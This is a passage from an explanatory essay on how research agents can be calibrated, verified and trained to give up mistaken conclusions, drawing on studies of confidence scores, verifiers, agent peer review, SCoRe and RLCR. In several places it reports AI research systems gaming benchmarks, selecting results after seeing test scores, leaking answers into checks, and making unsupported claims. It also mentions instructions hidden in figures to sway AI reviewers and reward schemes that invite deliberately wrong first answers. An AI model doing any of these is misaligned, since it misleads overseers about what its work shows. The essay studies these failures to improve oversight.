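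Without an answer key, developers can't easily measure a research agent's calibration. *Towards Trustworthy Report Generation* (2026) makes this point about open-ended reports, which have no definitive reference answers. Developers can instead ask the agent to predict results it will soon see. Before each rerun, the agent can state the probability of a gain, and the log will show whether the gain appeared. Developers can also ask about the evidence instead of the conclusion. *DualStake* (2026) found that search agents' ratings of the evidence they had retrieved were better calibrated than their confidence in the final answer. For the filter, the agent would rate how well one training run on each side of the comparison supports a two-point gain.

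### Three ways to get a better number

Developers can also calculate a confidence score from other information or train the model to state a better one. In *Agentic Confidence Calibration*, Zhang, Xiong and Wu (2026) used the probabilities that a language model assigns to each word it writes. They turned the probabilities from an agent's whole trace into 48 features, such as how the probabilities changed between steps, how unstable they were within a step, and what they were at the start and end. They then trained a simple statistical model to predict from these features whether the agent would succeed.

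On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the method raised AUROC from 0.59 for stated confidence to 0.71. On Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC rose only from 0.61 to 0.64, although calibration error fell from 0.66 to 0.03. The calibration error fell mostly because the method learned to assign low confidence to an agent that was usually wrong.

A score that works on one kind of task may fail on another. When Zhang, Xiong and Wu trained the method on a broad multiple-choice test and applied it to Humanity's Last Exam, AUROC stayed at about 0.64 but the calibration error rose to 0.50. A developer would therefore need past results from similar research before comparing such a score with a cost threshold.

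In *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (September 2026), Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla predicted an agent's success from the model's internal state, the long list of numbers from which it computes the next word. They recorded this state each time the model decided on an action. One method applied a simple statistical model to the average of the recorded states, and the other measured how the state changed during the run. They tested three small coding models on three kinds of programming task. In all nine combinations, one of the two methods had a higher AUROC than predictions from the 48 trace features, by between 0.03 and 0.14.

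Neither of the two was always better, so a developer would have to test both. The researchers left out the final "submit" action so that the method could not just learn what a submission looks like, and they tested every method on the same unseen tasks. But each model attempted each task only once, so the internal state may indicate that a task is easy rather than that this particular attempt is going well.

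In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Hathidara (2026) trained a small model to state, at every step, the probability that the whole attempt would succeed, and rewarded it according to how close that number was to the eventual outcome. On recorded runs from two kinds of text game and an online shop, AUROC rose from 0.46–0.58 to 0.68–0.85.

A formula that used only the step number and the length of the model's output scored between 0.79 and 0.86 on the same recordings. Steps late in a run are more likely to belong to a failure, since successful runs end sooner. After Hathidara removed the effect of both quantities, the trained model still scored between 0.63 and 0.81, compared with about 0.5 before training.

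Hathidara then trained the agent on its own live attempts at simulated household tasks, several per task, and compared different pairs of steps:

- *Any successful attempt with any failed one.* In the first three steps, AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79, depending on the reward.
- *Different tasks.* AUROC for ranking tasks by average confidence rose from 0.83 to between 0.85 and 0.90, though only one of the four increases was statistically significant.
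- *Successful and failed attempts at the same task.* AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 after it, with no significant improvement.
- *The same task at the same step number.* Again, there was no significant improvement.

The agent had learned to recognise hard tasks sooner, but not to tell a good attempt from a bad one. In a second game, it did get better at telling good attempts from bad ones in the first few steps. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to as little as 0.05, and Hathidara attributes much of the drop to the agent learning how rarely it succeeds.

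| Source of the score | AUROC of the comparison | AUROC of the method | Effects the study controlled for | Effects it did not separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trace features | 0.59–0.66 (stated confidence) | 0.64–0.75 | Fitting to the test data | Task difficulty, length of run |
| Internal state | 0.58–0.80 (trace features) | 0.70–0.84 | Fitting to the test data, signs of the final submission | Task difficulty |
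| Training on outcomes, recorded runs | 0.46–0.58 (before training) | 0.68–0.85 | Step number, length of output | Task difficulty (tested in the live runs) |

The table's rows come from different models and tasks, so they don't show which method is best. A discard rule most needs the ability to tell right from wrong within a single task, which Hathidara's household agent failed to learn. All the conclusions in a project belong to the same task, so knowing that the project is difficult doesn't tell the agent whether to discard its conclusion about the filter or the one about the learning rate.

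### An agent's track record

An agent can also judge a conclusion by how its earlier ones turned out. Suppose its log contains 20 findings that it held at about 80% and later retested, and 11 held up. If the filter is a typical finding, the agent should treat its 80% confidence as 55%. A strong rerun with no gain would then lower the probability to 21% rather than 47%. With only 20 past cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 34% to 74%, so the agent should keep updating the figure. It should also use past findings with similar evidence, since findings from a single training run probably fail more often than findings from five.

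Models make only limited use of such a record. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) offered models nine programming contracts in a row. A model earned a dollar for each success, lost one for each failure, and could decline any contract. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could do about half of them, and kept all its earlier results in its context.

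Some models, including several versions of Claude Sonnet, learned to decline more contracts and earned much more, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behaviour. Even after failing about half the time, every model still predicted success more than half the time. AUROC mostly improved only slightly, so the models that earned more did so mainly by becoming more cautious about all contracts. The models' decisions were roughly rational given their own estimates, so their poor choices came from inaccurate estimates.

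A track record alone has the same limitation. If the agent uses it to lower its confidence in every conclusion equally, the agent can infer that some of them are false but not which ones.

### Should evidence of unreliability lower confidence?

Philosophers call information about a person's own reliability as a thinker *higher-order evidence*, a label that *Recent Work on Higher-Order Evidence* traces to Thomas Kelly. If the agent learns that it has misread four of its last ten comparisons, it has a reason to doubt its reading that a colleague who read the same data independently does not have. An undercutting defeater such as leaked test data is different because it weakens the case for the filter no matter who looks at the data.

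Christensen (2010), in *Higher-Order Evidence*, argues that a thinker should lower their confidence in such cases. In his main example, someone solves a simple logic puzzle and then learns that their coffee contained a drug. The argument goes:

1. The drug makes 80% of people get such puzzles wrong almost every time, and they notice nothing unusual.
2. The thinker can't reason, "My answer is clearly right, so I must be one of the immune 20%." Someone the drug had affected could say the same with just as much conviction.
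3. They must therefore judge their reliability without relying on the reasoning that is in doubt.
4. Judged that way, their answer has only about a 20% chance of being right.
5. So they should become much less confident, even if they are in fact immune and their reasoning was perfect.

Christensen accepts that this has a drawback, because the immune thinker has to doubt an answer that follows logically from the facts of the puzzle and so can't give their evidence its full weight.

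Kelly resists the idea that higher-order evidence can override everything else. *Asymmetries in Peer Disagreement* (2009) discusses a case of two equally reliable people with the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One of them reads it correctly and says 20%, and the other says 80%. If each gives the other's opinion equal weight, both might move to 50%. Kelly's argument against this is roughly as follows:

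1. People should believe what all their evidence supports.
2. The original evidence is still part of that total after they learn that they disagree.
3. The two opinions pull equally hard in opposite directions, so the original evidence should still tip the balance towards 20%.
4. The person who read it correctly therefore has less reason to move.

This plausibly describes what the evidence supports, but it is hard to follow as advice because the person who said 80% also believes they read the evidence correctly. Christensen adds that someone can reject a complete ban on using their own reasoning and still have to discount that reasoning somewhat.

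Lasonen-Aarnio (2013), in *Higher-order evidence and the limits of defeat*, makes a more radical objection:

1. Suppose a belief is rational when it comes from following a correct rule, such as a valid rule of logic.
2. Misleading evidence of a mistake doesn't stop the rule from applying. The puzzle's answer still follows from the facts.
3. To say that the thinker should now give up the belief, we need a second requirement, that they have no evidence that the belief is flawed.
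4. The two requirements can then conflict, with one telling the thinker to believe the answer and the other to suspend judgement.
5. We could look for a single master rule that covers every case, accept that some situations have no right response, or rank the rules. Lasonen-Aarnio finds problems with all three.
6. She concludes that a belief can be rational even when the thinker has strong evidence that it is not.

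Others have tried to avoid this conclusion. Conee replies in *Higher-Order Defeat and Withholding Judgment* that her main argument doesn't apply to every theory on which higher-order evidence can defeat a belief. Skipper's *Higher-Order Defeat Without Epistemic Dilemmas* defends such defeat without accepting the conflict. In *Higher-Order Evidence and Normative Contextualism*, Bradley (2025) finds it highly plausible that people should lower their confidence, but notes that attempts to say precisely how have run into trouble. Bradley suggests that "ought" means different things in different contexts, so both answers can be true.

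Christensen's position is more useful for designing a research agent, because the designer has to choose one rule for many runs without knowing in which runs the agent will reason well. If an agent's findings of a certain kind hold up 55% of the time, a rule that lets it act as though they were 80% certain will lead to worse decisions on average. Lasonen-Aarnio may still be right that the agent's original confidence was justified in some of those runs.

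### Would a fallible agent have to discard everything?

Lasonen-Aarnio points out that higher-order defeat could undermine almost any belief, since we can imagine strong enough evidence that the process behind it was flawed. A research agent has real evidence of this kind in its log, which is full of its own mistakes, so it might seem obliged to give up every conclusion.

How much an agent should lower its confidence depends on how often it is wrong, so evidence that it is fallible is not enough to justify discarding a finding. Suppose 85% of its findings hold up, and keeping a false finding is as harmful as discarding a true one. The agent should then keep a typical finding, because 85% is well above the 50% threshold. Once it has corrected its confidence to 85%, it has already accounted for its fallibility. If it lowers the figure again each time it remembers that it makes mistakes, it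 will end up discarding findings prematurely.

The worry is more serious if keeping a false finding is nine times as harmful as dropping a true one. The threshold is then 0.9, and an agent that could not tell its findings apart would have to discard them all unless it retested them. At 85%, one strong rerun would reduce the expected harm by more than half the harm of dropping a true finding, so the agent should normally retest the findings that matter most before discarding them.

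If the agent's judgement is in doubt, so are its decisions to discard conclusions. An agent that often misreads its results will sometimes see a failure where there was none. Its record should therefore include the conclusions it dropped and whether they later proved true, because otherwise it will learn only to be more suspicious.

Christensen describes another solution. A scientist decides on Sunday what each possible result of an experiment would mean, then learns on Monday that someone has drugged her coffee. If she could remember Sunday's judgement perfectly, and had good reason to trust that memory, she could rely on it instead of her reasoning on Monday. People seldom have such memories, but an agent can log its interpretation of each possible result before it sees the actual one. The log protects it from misreading the result later in the run, but not from a weakness the model already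 had when it wrote the entry.

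## Checks by a separate verifier

An agent's confidence is a poor guide to which of its conclusions on a single task are false, so a developer may want a verifier to check whether they hold. A verifier can be a person, program or model, as long as it is separate from the step that produced the conclusion. A new session of the same model can act as a verifier, though it may have the same weaknesses.

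### What a verifier can see

Which faults a verifier can find depends on how much of the work it can access. A proof checker such as Lean can examine every step of an argument. If it rejects a step, the argument doesn't establish the theorem. If it accepts the proof, the theorem follows from the premises the author declared. *Beyond Natural Language* (2026) points out that this guarantee depends on those premises, which may be wrong.

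A valid proof can also prove the wrong thing. Suppose an agent wants to show that every "stable" network has some useful property, but its formal definition of "stable" is so strict that no network meets it. The formal statement is then trivially true, so Lean accepts the proof, but the agent has learned nothing about real networks. Torres (2026), in issue *No. 036* of the newsletter *The Hallway Track*, reports that the Lean version of a theorem in an OpenAI preprint on matrix multiplication differs from the version in the text. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that no mechanical check can settle whether the two versions match, so an agent or a person has to read both.

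To check a claim such as "the data filter adds two points", the agent needs someone to rerun the code or read the work, because a proof checker cannot establish that a filter works. Rerunning the code and reading the work reveal different faults in the claim.

| Fault | Rerun with the same random seed | Rerun with new seeds | Model that reads code and logs | Model that reads only the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
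| The report gives the wrong number | Finds it | May find it | Can find it in the log | Misses it, unless the report contradicts itself |
| Test examples leaked into training | Misses it, because the gain returns | Misses it | Can find it in the filter script | Misses it |
| The gain was luck | Misses it | Finds it, with enough runs | Can see that there was one run per side, but can't settle it | The same, if the report gives the number of runs |
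| The claim is broader than the experiment | Misses it | Misses it | Can find it | Can find it, if the report describes the experiment accurately |

A model that reads only the report has to trust the agent's account of what it did. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes Luo and colleagues' audit of two open-source research systems. The systems had chosen favourable benchmarks, selected results after seeing test scores, and used synthetic or incomplete data without saying so. A language model detected these flaws far more reliably from the logs and code than from the generated paper alone. *The Agentic Scientist* also cites a study by Gaddipati and colleagues in which experts reviewed ten agent-written papers that an automated review system had accepted. In 59% of their reviews, the experts reported fabricated or unsupported claims.

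Models have become much better at finding errors. In 2025, *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested them on 83 published papers containing 91 errors, each serious enough for a correction or retraction, and no model scored above about 21%. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott (2026), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, tested models on papers that evaluate public policies. Early reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found five in six, and in July OpenAI's Codex 5.6 Sol found 99% in papers with one error each. The models found a smaller share when a paper contained several errors, as a long research project probably would.

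### When most flags are wrong

Even a verifier that finds most errors can be wrong in most of its objections. Suppose it flags 80% of false conclusions and 15% of true ones. If 30 of an agent's 100 conclusions are false, the verifier flags 24 of them and about 10 of the 70 true ones, so about 70% of its flags are right. If only 5 are false, it flags 4 of them and about 14 of the 95 true ones, and only about 22% of its flags are right. In general, if a share $f$ of the conclusions is false, the share of flags that are right is

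$$\frac{0.8f}{0.8f + 0.15(1-f)}.$$

If only 5 are false, an agent that discarded everything the verifier flagged would lose 14 true conclusions to remove 4 false ones. This is worthwhile only if keeping a false conclusion does more than about 3.6 times as much harm as dropping a true one.

The flag is still a good reason to retest. It lowers the probability that a conclusion is true from 95% to 78%. If the conclusion were about the data filter, a strong rerun that showed no gain would lower the probability further, to 44%, and one that showed a gain would raise it to 97%.

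When errors are rare, catching more of them barely improves the accuracy of a verifier's flags. If 5 in 100 conclusions are false, a verifier that catches 80% of the false ones and wrongly flags 15% of the true ones is right in 22% of its flags. Catching 99% of the false ones would raise that to only 26%, whereas cutting the false-alarm rate to 3% while still catching 80% would raise it to 58%. A developer choosing a verifier therefore needs to know its false-alarm rate as well as the share of errors it finds.

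Tests of verifiers often contain a far higher proportion of errors than real work does. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) describes a test in which an auditor receives 50 claims from an agent's report, 25 of which the researchers have corrupted. This is a fair way to compare auditors, but 84% of the flags raised by the verifier in the example would be correct on this test, and a developer might wrongly expect the same rate when it checks a careful agent's conclusions.

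*AI reviews are the new normal* (2026), a Proofs and Prompts post by the mathematician Tim Gehrunger, gives an idea of real error rates. It classifies mathematics preprints by the counterexamples found to their claims. Of 656 papers from before August 2026, 5.95% had a major error, meaning a central claim needed reworking. Of 137 papers from August and September, two (1.46%) did. With the 80% and 15% rates above, 25% of a verifier's flags would be right on the older papers and 7% on the newer ones.

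The newer sample is small, but the drop has a plausible explanation. Many colleagues have told Gehrunger that they now run their drafts through an AI model before posting them. Similarly, when an agent checks its own work carefully, fewer of the conclusions it submits are false, so a larger share of the verifier's flags will be mistaken.

### The astrophysics audit

An audit of published astrophysics in November 2026 shows how unreliable unchecked flags can be. Its organisers said that Claude Opus 5.5 had identified 872 major errors. The computer scientist Greg Durrett looked into the claim with Paul Torrey, a computational astrophysicist, who examined a few of the errors in papers he knew. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports that many of the "errors" were the AI's own mistakes, and that experts could spot them quickly.

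The first item on the list was about a paper on how a galaxy's mass relates to the amount of heavy elements in it. The audit disputed the paper's claim that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the claim was perhaps generous but supported by evidence. The audit's replacement relied heavily on a single way of calibrating the measurements. Astronomers generally avoid relying on one calibration because each is known to be uncertain. If the original researchers had accepted the correction, they would have replaced a defensible conclusion with a worse one.

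The audit was also less thorough than it sounded. Its organisers said it covered 50,000 papers, but most of those went through a shallow screen for problems such as plagiarism and retractions, and that screen found very little. The 872 errors came from a closer reading of 659 papers, an average of more than one per paper. Torrey did not check a random sample of the errors, so his review can't show what share are real.

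Other audits have gone much better. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) describes using AI to check a few dozen published mathematics papers. The AI flagged mistakes in five, and Castillo-Ramirez confirmed all five. One was in a proof from his own 2023 paper, in a section he had long doubted. Mathematics may suit this kind of audit because a reader can follow a faulty step and see that it fails, while a claim like "simulations match observations" depends on how close the match has to be. Five flags are also too few to establish a false-alarm rate.

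### Three checks by the same model

If one flag is often wrong, an agent could run the check twice more, but three runs of the same model aren't independent. If they were, each flag would multiply the odds that the conclusion is false by 0.8/0.15, or about 5.3, and three flags would multiply them by about 152. Repeating the check averages out random slips, but if the model's training left it unable to recognise a certain kind of leak, it will probably miss that leak every time.

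Suppose the three runs' verdicts are always identical for half of all conclusions and independent for the other half. Each run still flags 80% of false conclusions and 15% of true ones. The table compares this case with fully shared and fully independent verdicts.

| Checks | Unanimous flags that are right, if 30 in 100 are false | The same, if 5 in 100 are false | False conclusions that no check flags |
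|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 70% | 22% | 20% |
| Three independent checks | 98% | 89% | 0.8% |
| Three checks that share a verdict half the time | 79% | 31% | 10% |
| Three checks that always agree | 70% | 22% | 20% |

When half the verdicts are shared, flags from all three checks are only slightly better evidence than a flag from one. A unanimous pass is also less reassuring, because one in ten false conclusions passes all three checks, compared with fewer than one in a hundred when the checks are independent.

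Language models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as models improve. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

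Models also favour their own output. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used questions with known answers and found that strong models often preferred their own answers because those answers were better. But strong models were also more likely than weaker ones to prefer their own answers when those answers were wrong. Reasoning at length before judging reduced this bias. These studies tested models that are now well behind the best, and newer ones may behave differently.

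Wizwand's *Error Discovery on 30 artifacts*, a leaderboard with results from March 2026, gives a rough idea of what a second review adds. One round of review found 53% of the errors, and 30% of its findings were correct. With a second round, three methods found 59% to 62% of the errors, but only 17% to 20% of their findings were correct. The method with the most findings raised the average number from 9.3 to 18.4. On average, the extra findings included about half a real error and more than four false alarms, and the rest were duplicates. The leaderboard has little detail on how the reviews worked, so this is weak evidence.

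A verifier built on a different model should share fewer errors with the agent it checks. The fact-checking company Lenz gave five leading models 1,000 claims from its users. The models did not reach a consensus on 63% of the claims that all five rated. They are therefore far from interchangeable, but the study measured only agreement, so it doesn't show how often all five made the same mistake. According to Torres, MoltJournal, an online journal where AI agents review one another's papers, draws each review panel from different model families where it can. Torres also reports that Yue Shen's team used a separate reviewing agent in a protein-design competition. The reviewer helped but did not guarantee correct work, because the agents shared assumptions.

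### Turning criticisms into code

*A Society of AI Scientists* (Ahmad, Schmidgall and colleagues, November 2026) compares several of these checks on the same body of work. For twelve weeks, 936 agents run by 35 laboratories wrote 936 studies and reviewed one another. About two-thirds of the agents used Claude models. Most experiments were on small open language models, so other agents could check the results by running code. In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in total (Maier, *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, 2026).

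Of the 62 agents in the first laboratory, 20 openly corrected their own claims without a referee before publishing them. They made 32 corrections, often within hours. The count doesn't show how many of the other 42 had something to correct, or whether any of the corrections replaced a true claim.

The journal's text-only referees caught the flaw in 11 of 16 flawed drafts but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions. At those rates, the objection is almost worthless as evidence. If 30% of drafts were flawed, a draft that received the objection would have a 32% chance of being flawed.

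The corrected versions disclosed the limitation, though a referee can reasonably object to a weakness that an author has admitted but not fixed. Other research agents have responded to reviews by adding caveats without changing the experiment. But the referees could not tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one, so an agent could not learn from their objections whether its correction was enough.

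Access to the code made a large difference. When a lack of funds stopped the referee panel, the journal's editor, also an agent, read the code behind three waiting submissions. Within 15 minutes it found a serious fault in each:

- One study's checking program looked up the answer key.
- Another study's prompt gave the model the functions it was supposed to discover.
- In the third, a script overwrote failed attempts with the correct answer.

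Less than two minutes after the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found that benchmark answers had leaked into it, and withdrew it. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The agent had not withdrawn the paper before the warning, so it may have needed someone else to point out what to look for.

A guest editor then wrote scripts to test 276 of the referees' criticisms against the original data. Of the 156 major criticisms, 77 overturned the study's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 minor ones. An agent that discarded its conclusion after every major criticism and ignored the minor ones would have dropped 79 conclusions that survived the test and kept 24 that failed. The scripts gave a much better reason to keep or discard a conclusion than the referees' opinions did, though surviving one script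 doesn't prove a conclusion true.

Running code is less helpful for checking what a result means. Agents auditing headline findings recomputed them from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. Yet 68% of the 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. Agents once plotted a "collapse" of self-improvement that was thousands of rate-limit errors, which a server returns when it receives too many requests. Rerunning that analysis on the same files would have reproduced the apparent collapse.

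### Judging a whole line of research

An agent can use a script to test a criticism of one finding, but not to decide whether its approach is worth another week of work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measures how well models make a related judgement about AI safety research proposals. Experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark has 92 pairs and uses only judgements in which the researchers were strongly confident.

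Claude Fable 5 chose the proposal the researchers preferred in 60% of the pairs. An experienced researcher would do so in an estimated 77% of pairs, and guessing would give 50%. With so few pairs, the model's true rate could be anywhere from about 50% to 70%. Newer models have not clearly improved. Sarah Wang (November 2026) reran the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*.

These scores measure agreement with researchers, who may be wrong about which proposal would work. A commenter on the online forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models in *TASTE* had enough resources to form a considered opinion. *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026) reports a similar gap on a much larger scale. In that study, 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had derived from their own papers, and AI judges agreed only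 weakly with the scientists' ratings.

*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tests a model's choices against results rather than opinions. It uses points in recorded runs where an agent could have gone in either of two directions, and the model chooses one before seeing which turned out better. A model trained to make these choices better then advised a second agent, whose success rate rose from 14.6% to 33.7%. A separate adviser can therefore help an agent choose its direction, at least on tasks with a measurable outcome. The paper also cites research showing that judgements of ideas often reverse after someone tries the ideas, so an agent should be reluctant to drop an untested approach just because a verifier rates it as unpromising.

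### Should the agent make the decision at all?

Some developers want to take the decision away from the agent that produced the conclusion. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models are more likely to miss an error in their own answer than the same error in someone else's, and old reasoning in the context affects what they write next.
2. An agent that makes the decision also chooses which criticism to act on. Both Opus agents in Kirgis and colleagues' study cited the most lenient reviewing tool in their final reports.
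3. A separate verifier can start without the old reasoning and run on a different model.
4. The verifier will therefore judge the conclusion more accurately, so it should decide.

*Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026) describes a laboratory where some agents propose ideas and carry out experiments, while independent reviewers with separate contexts evaluate the claims. This separation is meant to keep agents from confirming their own assumptions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents look for ways to train deception and other unwanted behaviour out of models, and used benchmark scores to decide whether the fixes worked. They regard this work as comparatively safe to automate because the benchmark is objective.

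The first three steps are plausible, but the fourth doesn't follow from them. The text-only referees in *A Society of AI Scientists* were separate from the agents they reviewed, but their objections were little help in telling flawed drafts from corrected ones.

Someone also has to judge the verifier. Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott treat this as a version of an older problem in economics, in which an employer who hires a monitor must also check whether the monitor is reliable. They found that verifiers' confidence scores were too poorly calibrated to show when a person could skip the review.

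Benchmarks and experts make mistakes too, so neither is a reliable last resort. In an audit described in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Sous, 2026), specialists examined answers that physics benchmarks had marked wrong and traced most of these failures to faulty reference solutions, grading errors or unclear questions. After they repaired or removed the faulty questions in one set, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 47.3% to 78.7%. An agent that deferred to the original answer key would have abandoned many correct answers. In a test reported in *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026), specialists working without assistance were only 60.8% accurate when they checked claims from research reports.

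Expert audits can check a verifier without requiring an endless chain of verifiers. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* proposes that experts check a random sample of the claims that reviewing agents have accepted, publish the error rate, and repeat the audit whenever the models change. If 5 of 100 sampled claims were false, the true rate would probably be between 2% and 11%. This sample only reveals false conclusions that the verifier accepted, so the experts also have to sample its rejections to estimate how many true conclusions it rejected.

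The producing agent may also know things that the verifier doesn't. Suppose a verifier finds two cancelled training runs in the log and suspects that the agent hid unfavourable results. The agent may have cancelled both because the disk was full. It should get the chance to say so, though an agent attached to its conclusion could invent an equally good excuse. The verifier can settle this by checking the system's record of disk space. The verifier can learn much of what the agent knows from records like this, if the agent logs it at the time.

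Giving a verifier the final say also creates an incentive to deceive it. Torres cites cases where researchers hid instructions in published figures to influence AI reviewers. An agent that learned to get past its verifier could do the same, or leave out whatever the verifier usually objects to.

It is better to let the verifier demand a test but not order the agent to discard a conclusion. *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that a community of agents needs challenges that lead to real corrections and a way to tell substantive criticism from unproductive dispute. Turning a criticism into a test can meet both needs. On AITRAP, the platform where Lei and Lei followed a claim about "bridges", other agents' challenges forced the claim's author to make it testable. A rule fixed before the deciding data arrived then settled the claim.

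If a verifier flags a possible leak in the filter script, the agent would have to compare the training and test examples and drop the day-one result if any match. If the verifier suspects that the gain was luck, the agent would rerun the comparison under a discard condition it had already written down. When no test is practical, the agent could use the cost threshold instead. It would use the verifier's measured track record to work out how much a flag should lower the probability that the result is correct.

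## Training an agent to give up mistaken conclusions

Verifiers will never check most of an agent's smaller conclusions, and the agent has to interpret the results of the tests they require. Developers therefore want the model itself to drop conclusions that fail and keep those that hold up. The leading companies publish documents describing the character they want their models to have, and these documents partly cover this trait.

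### What developers ask for

*Claude's Constitution* describes the values and behaviour Anthropic wants from its Claude models, and Anthropic uses it in training. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to be calibrated and to examine convenient conclusions at least as critically as inconvenient ones. Claude should take ownership of its mistakes without excessive anxiety, and should not give deliberately vague answers to avoid controversy. On long autonomous tasks, Anthropic wants Claude to beware of reasoning its way to whatever conclusion would let it finish. Claude may instead report that it can't see a way to do the task as specified.

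OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which the company reorganised around five values in October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One value is honesty and transparency, which *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. The February 2025 version had rules headed "Express uncertainty" and "Don't be sycophantic" (Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*).

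These values rule out some of the behaviour seen in research agents, such as overstating results. But honesty is mainly about whether a model's statements match its beliefs. An entrenched agent believes its false conclusion, so it is being honest when it reports that the data filter adds two points. Anthropic's request for even-handed scrutiny is more relevant to this problem because it concerns how the model forms its beliefs.

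Holding firm under pressure is also harder to define in research. The agent should keep its conclusion if a user insists without evidence that the filter is useless. If a rerun shows no gain, the agent should become less confident, but perhaps not enough to drop the filter. General values don't determine how many failed reruns would justify dropping it, or what to do about the six experiments that used it.

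Worked examples could help if they covered close decisions. Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* that many of the spec's new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A better example for a research agent would be a pair of nearly identical logs where the agent should drop its finding in only one.

Anthropic acknowledges that Claude's behaviour may fall short of the constitution. A written description of behaviour needs training methods that produce that behaviour, and the most common method doesn't produce it.

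### Why rewarding right answers is not enough

Developers usually train reasoning models by giving them a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. A model therefore gets the same reward for a lucky guess as for a well-supported answer, and no more for admitting ignorance than for making a confident mistake.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, this way on questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Its accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but its stated confidence became useless. Its calibration error was 0.37, which is what a model that is right 63% of the time would get by always claiming certainty. Its AUROC was 0.50, meaning its confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing.

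The reward also may not distinguish a research agent that gives up a false conclusion from one that keeps it. Suppose two agents adopt a filter that has no effect, believing it raises accuracy. One drops it on day three but never finds another way to raise accuracy, and the other keeps it to the end. If both fail the task, both get zero, although the first now has one fewer false belief. A third agent might keep the filter and succeed for unrelated reasons, and training would then reinforce everything it did, including keeping the filter.

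Bisht and colleagues argue that training on published papers can't teach a model when to abandon a hypothesis, because scientists rarely publish the ideas they gave up. They cite Ding and Li (2025), who found that language models in simulated discovery tasks could extend known results but consistently failed to notice anomalies that should have led them to abandon a hypothesis.

### SCoRe: rewarding a better second attempt

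Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, found that when a model answers twice and is rewarded for the second answer, it tends to learn to give its best answer first and then repeat it with few or no changes. Repeating a good answer gets the same reward as correcting a bad one and is easier to learn.

Fine-tuning on recorded corrections, where the model learns to imitate examples, didn't work well either. The errors in the recordings differed from those the model made after training, and models often learned to change very little. Kumar and colleagues designed a method called SCoRe to avoid both problems:

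1. In the first stage, the training rewards only the second answer and keeps the first answers close to those of the original model. The model can't raise its reward much by answering better the first time, so it has to learn to revise.
2. In the second stage, the training rewards both answers and adds a bonus of $\alpha(r_2 - r_1)$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

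Leaving aside a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, the second stage gives these rewards:

| First answer | Second answer | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | $2$ |
| Wrong | Right | $1 + \alpha$ |
| Right | Wrong | $1 - \alpha$ |
| Wrong | Wrong | $0$ |

The researchers tested SCoRe with Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics.

| | Original model | After SCoRe |
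|---|---|---|
| First answer right | 52.6% | 60.0% |
| Second answer right | 41.4% | 64.4% |
| Changed from wrong to right | 4.6% | 5.8% |
| Changed from right to wrong | 15.8% | 1.4% |

Before training with SCoRe, revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 percentage points. Afterward, revising raised it by 4.4 points, an improvement of 15.6. Of that improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and the rest came from correcting slightly more wrong answers. SCoRe therefore did much more to stop the model from discarding correct conclusions than to make it give up mistaken ones.

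If $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the bonus also gives a model more reward for correcting a wrong first answer than for being right both times. A model that could already answer correctly could therefore increase its reward by deliberately getting the first answer wrong. This can't have happened on a large scale, since first answers became more accurate during training, but any reward for changing an answer creates the same incentive.

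SCoRe also trained the model to revise its answer once, with no new information. A research agent has to revise its conclusions after an experiment, when the evidence has changed and the right answer may be unknown.

### RLCR: rewarding honest confidence

Damani and colleagues take a different approach, which rewards the model for knowing how likely it is to be right. In their method, RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), the model gives an answer, analyses its uncertainty and states a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. Let $z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward is

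$$R = z - (q - z)^2.$$

The first term rewards a right answer, and the second is the Brier score, which penalises misplaced confidence. To see why honesty is the best policy, suppose the answer has a probability $p$ of being right:

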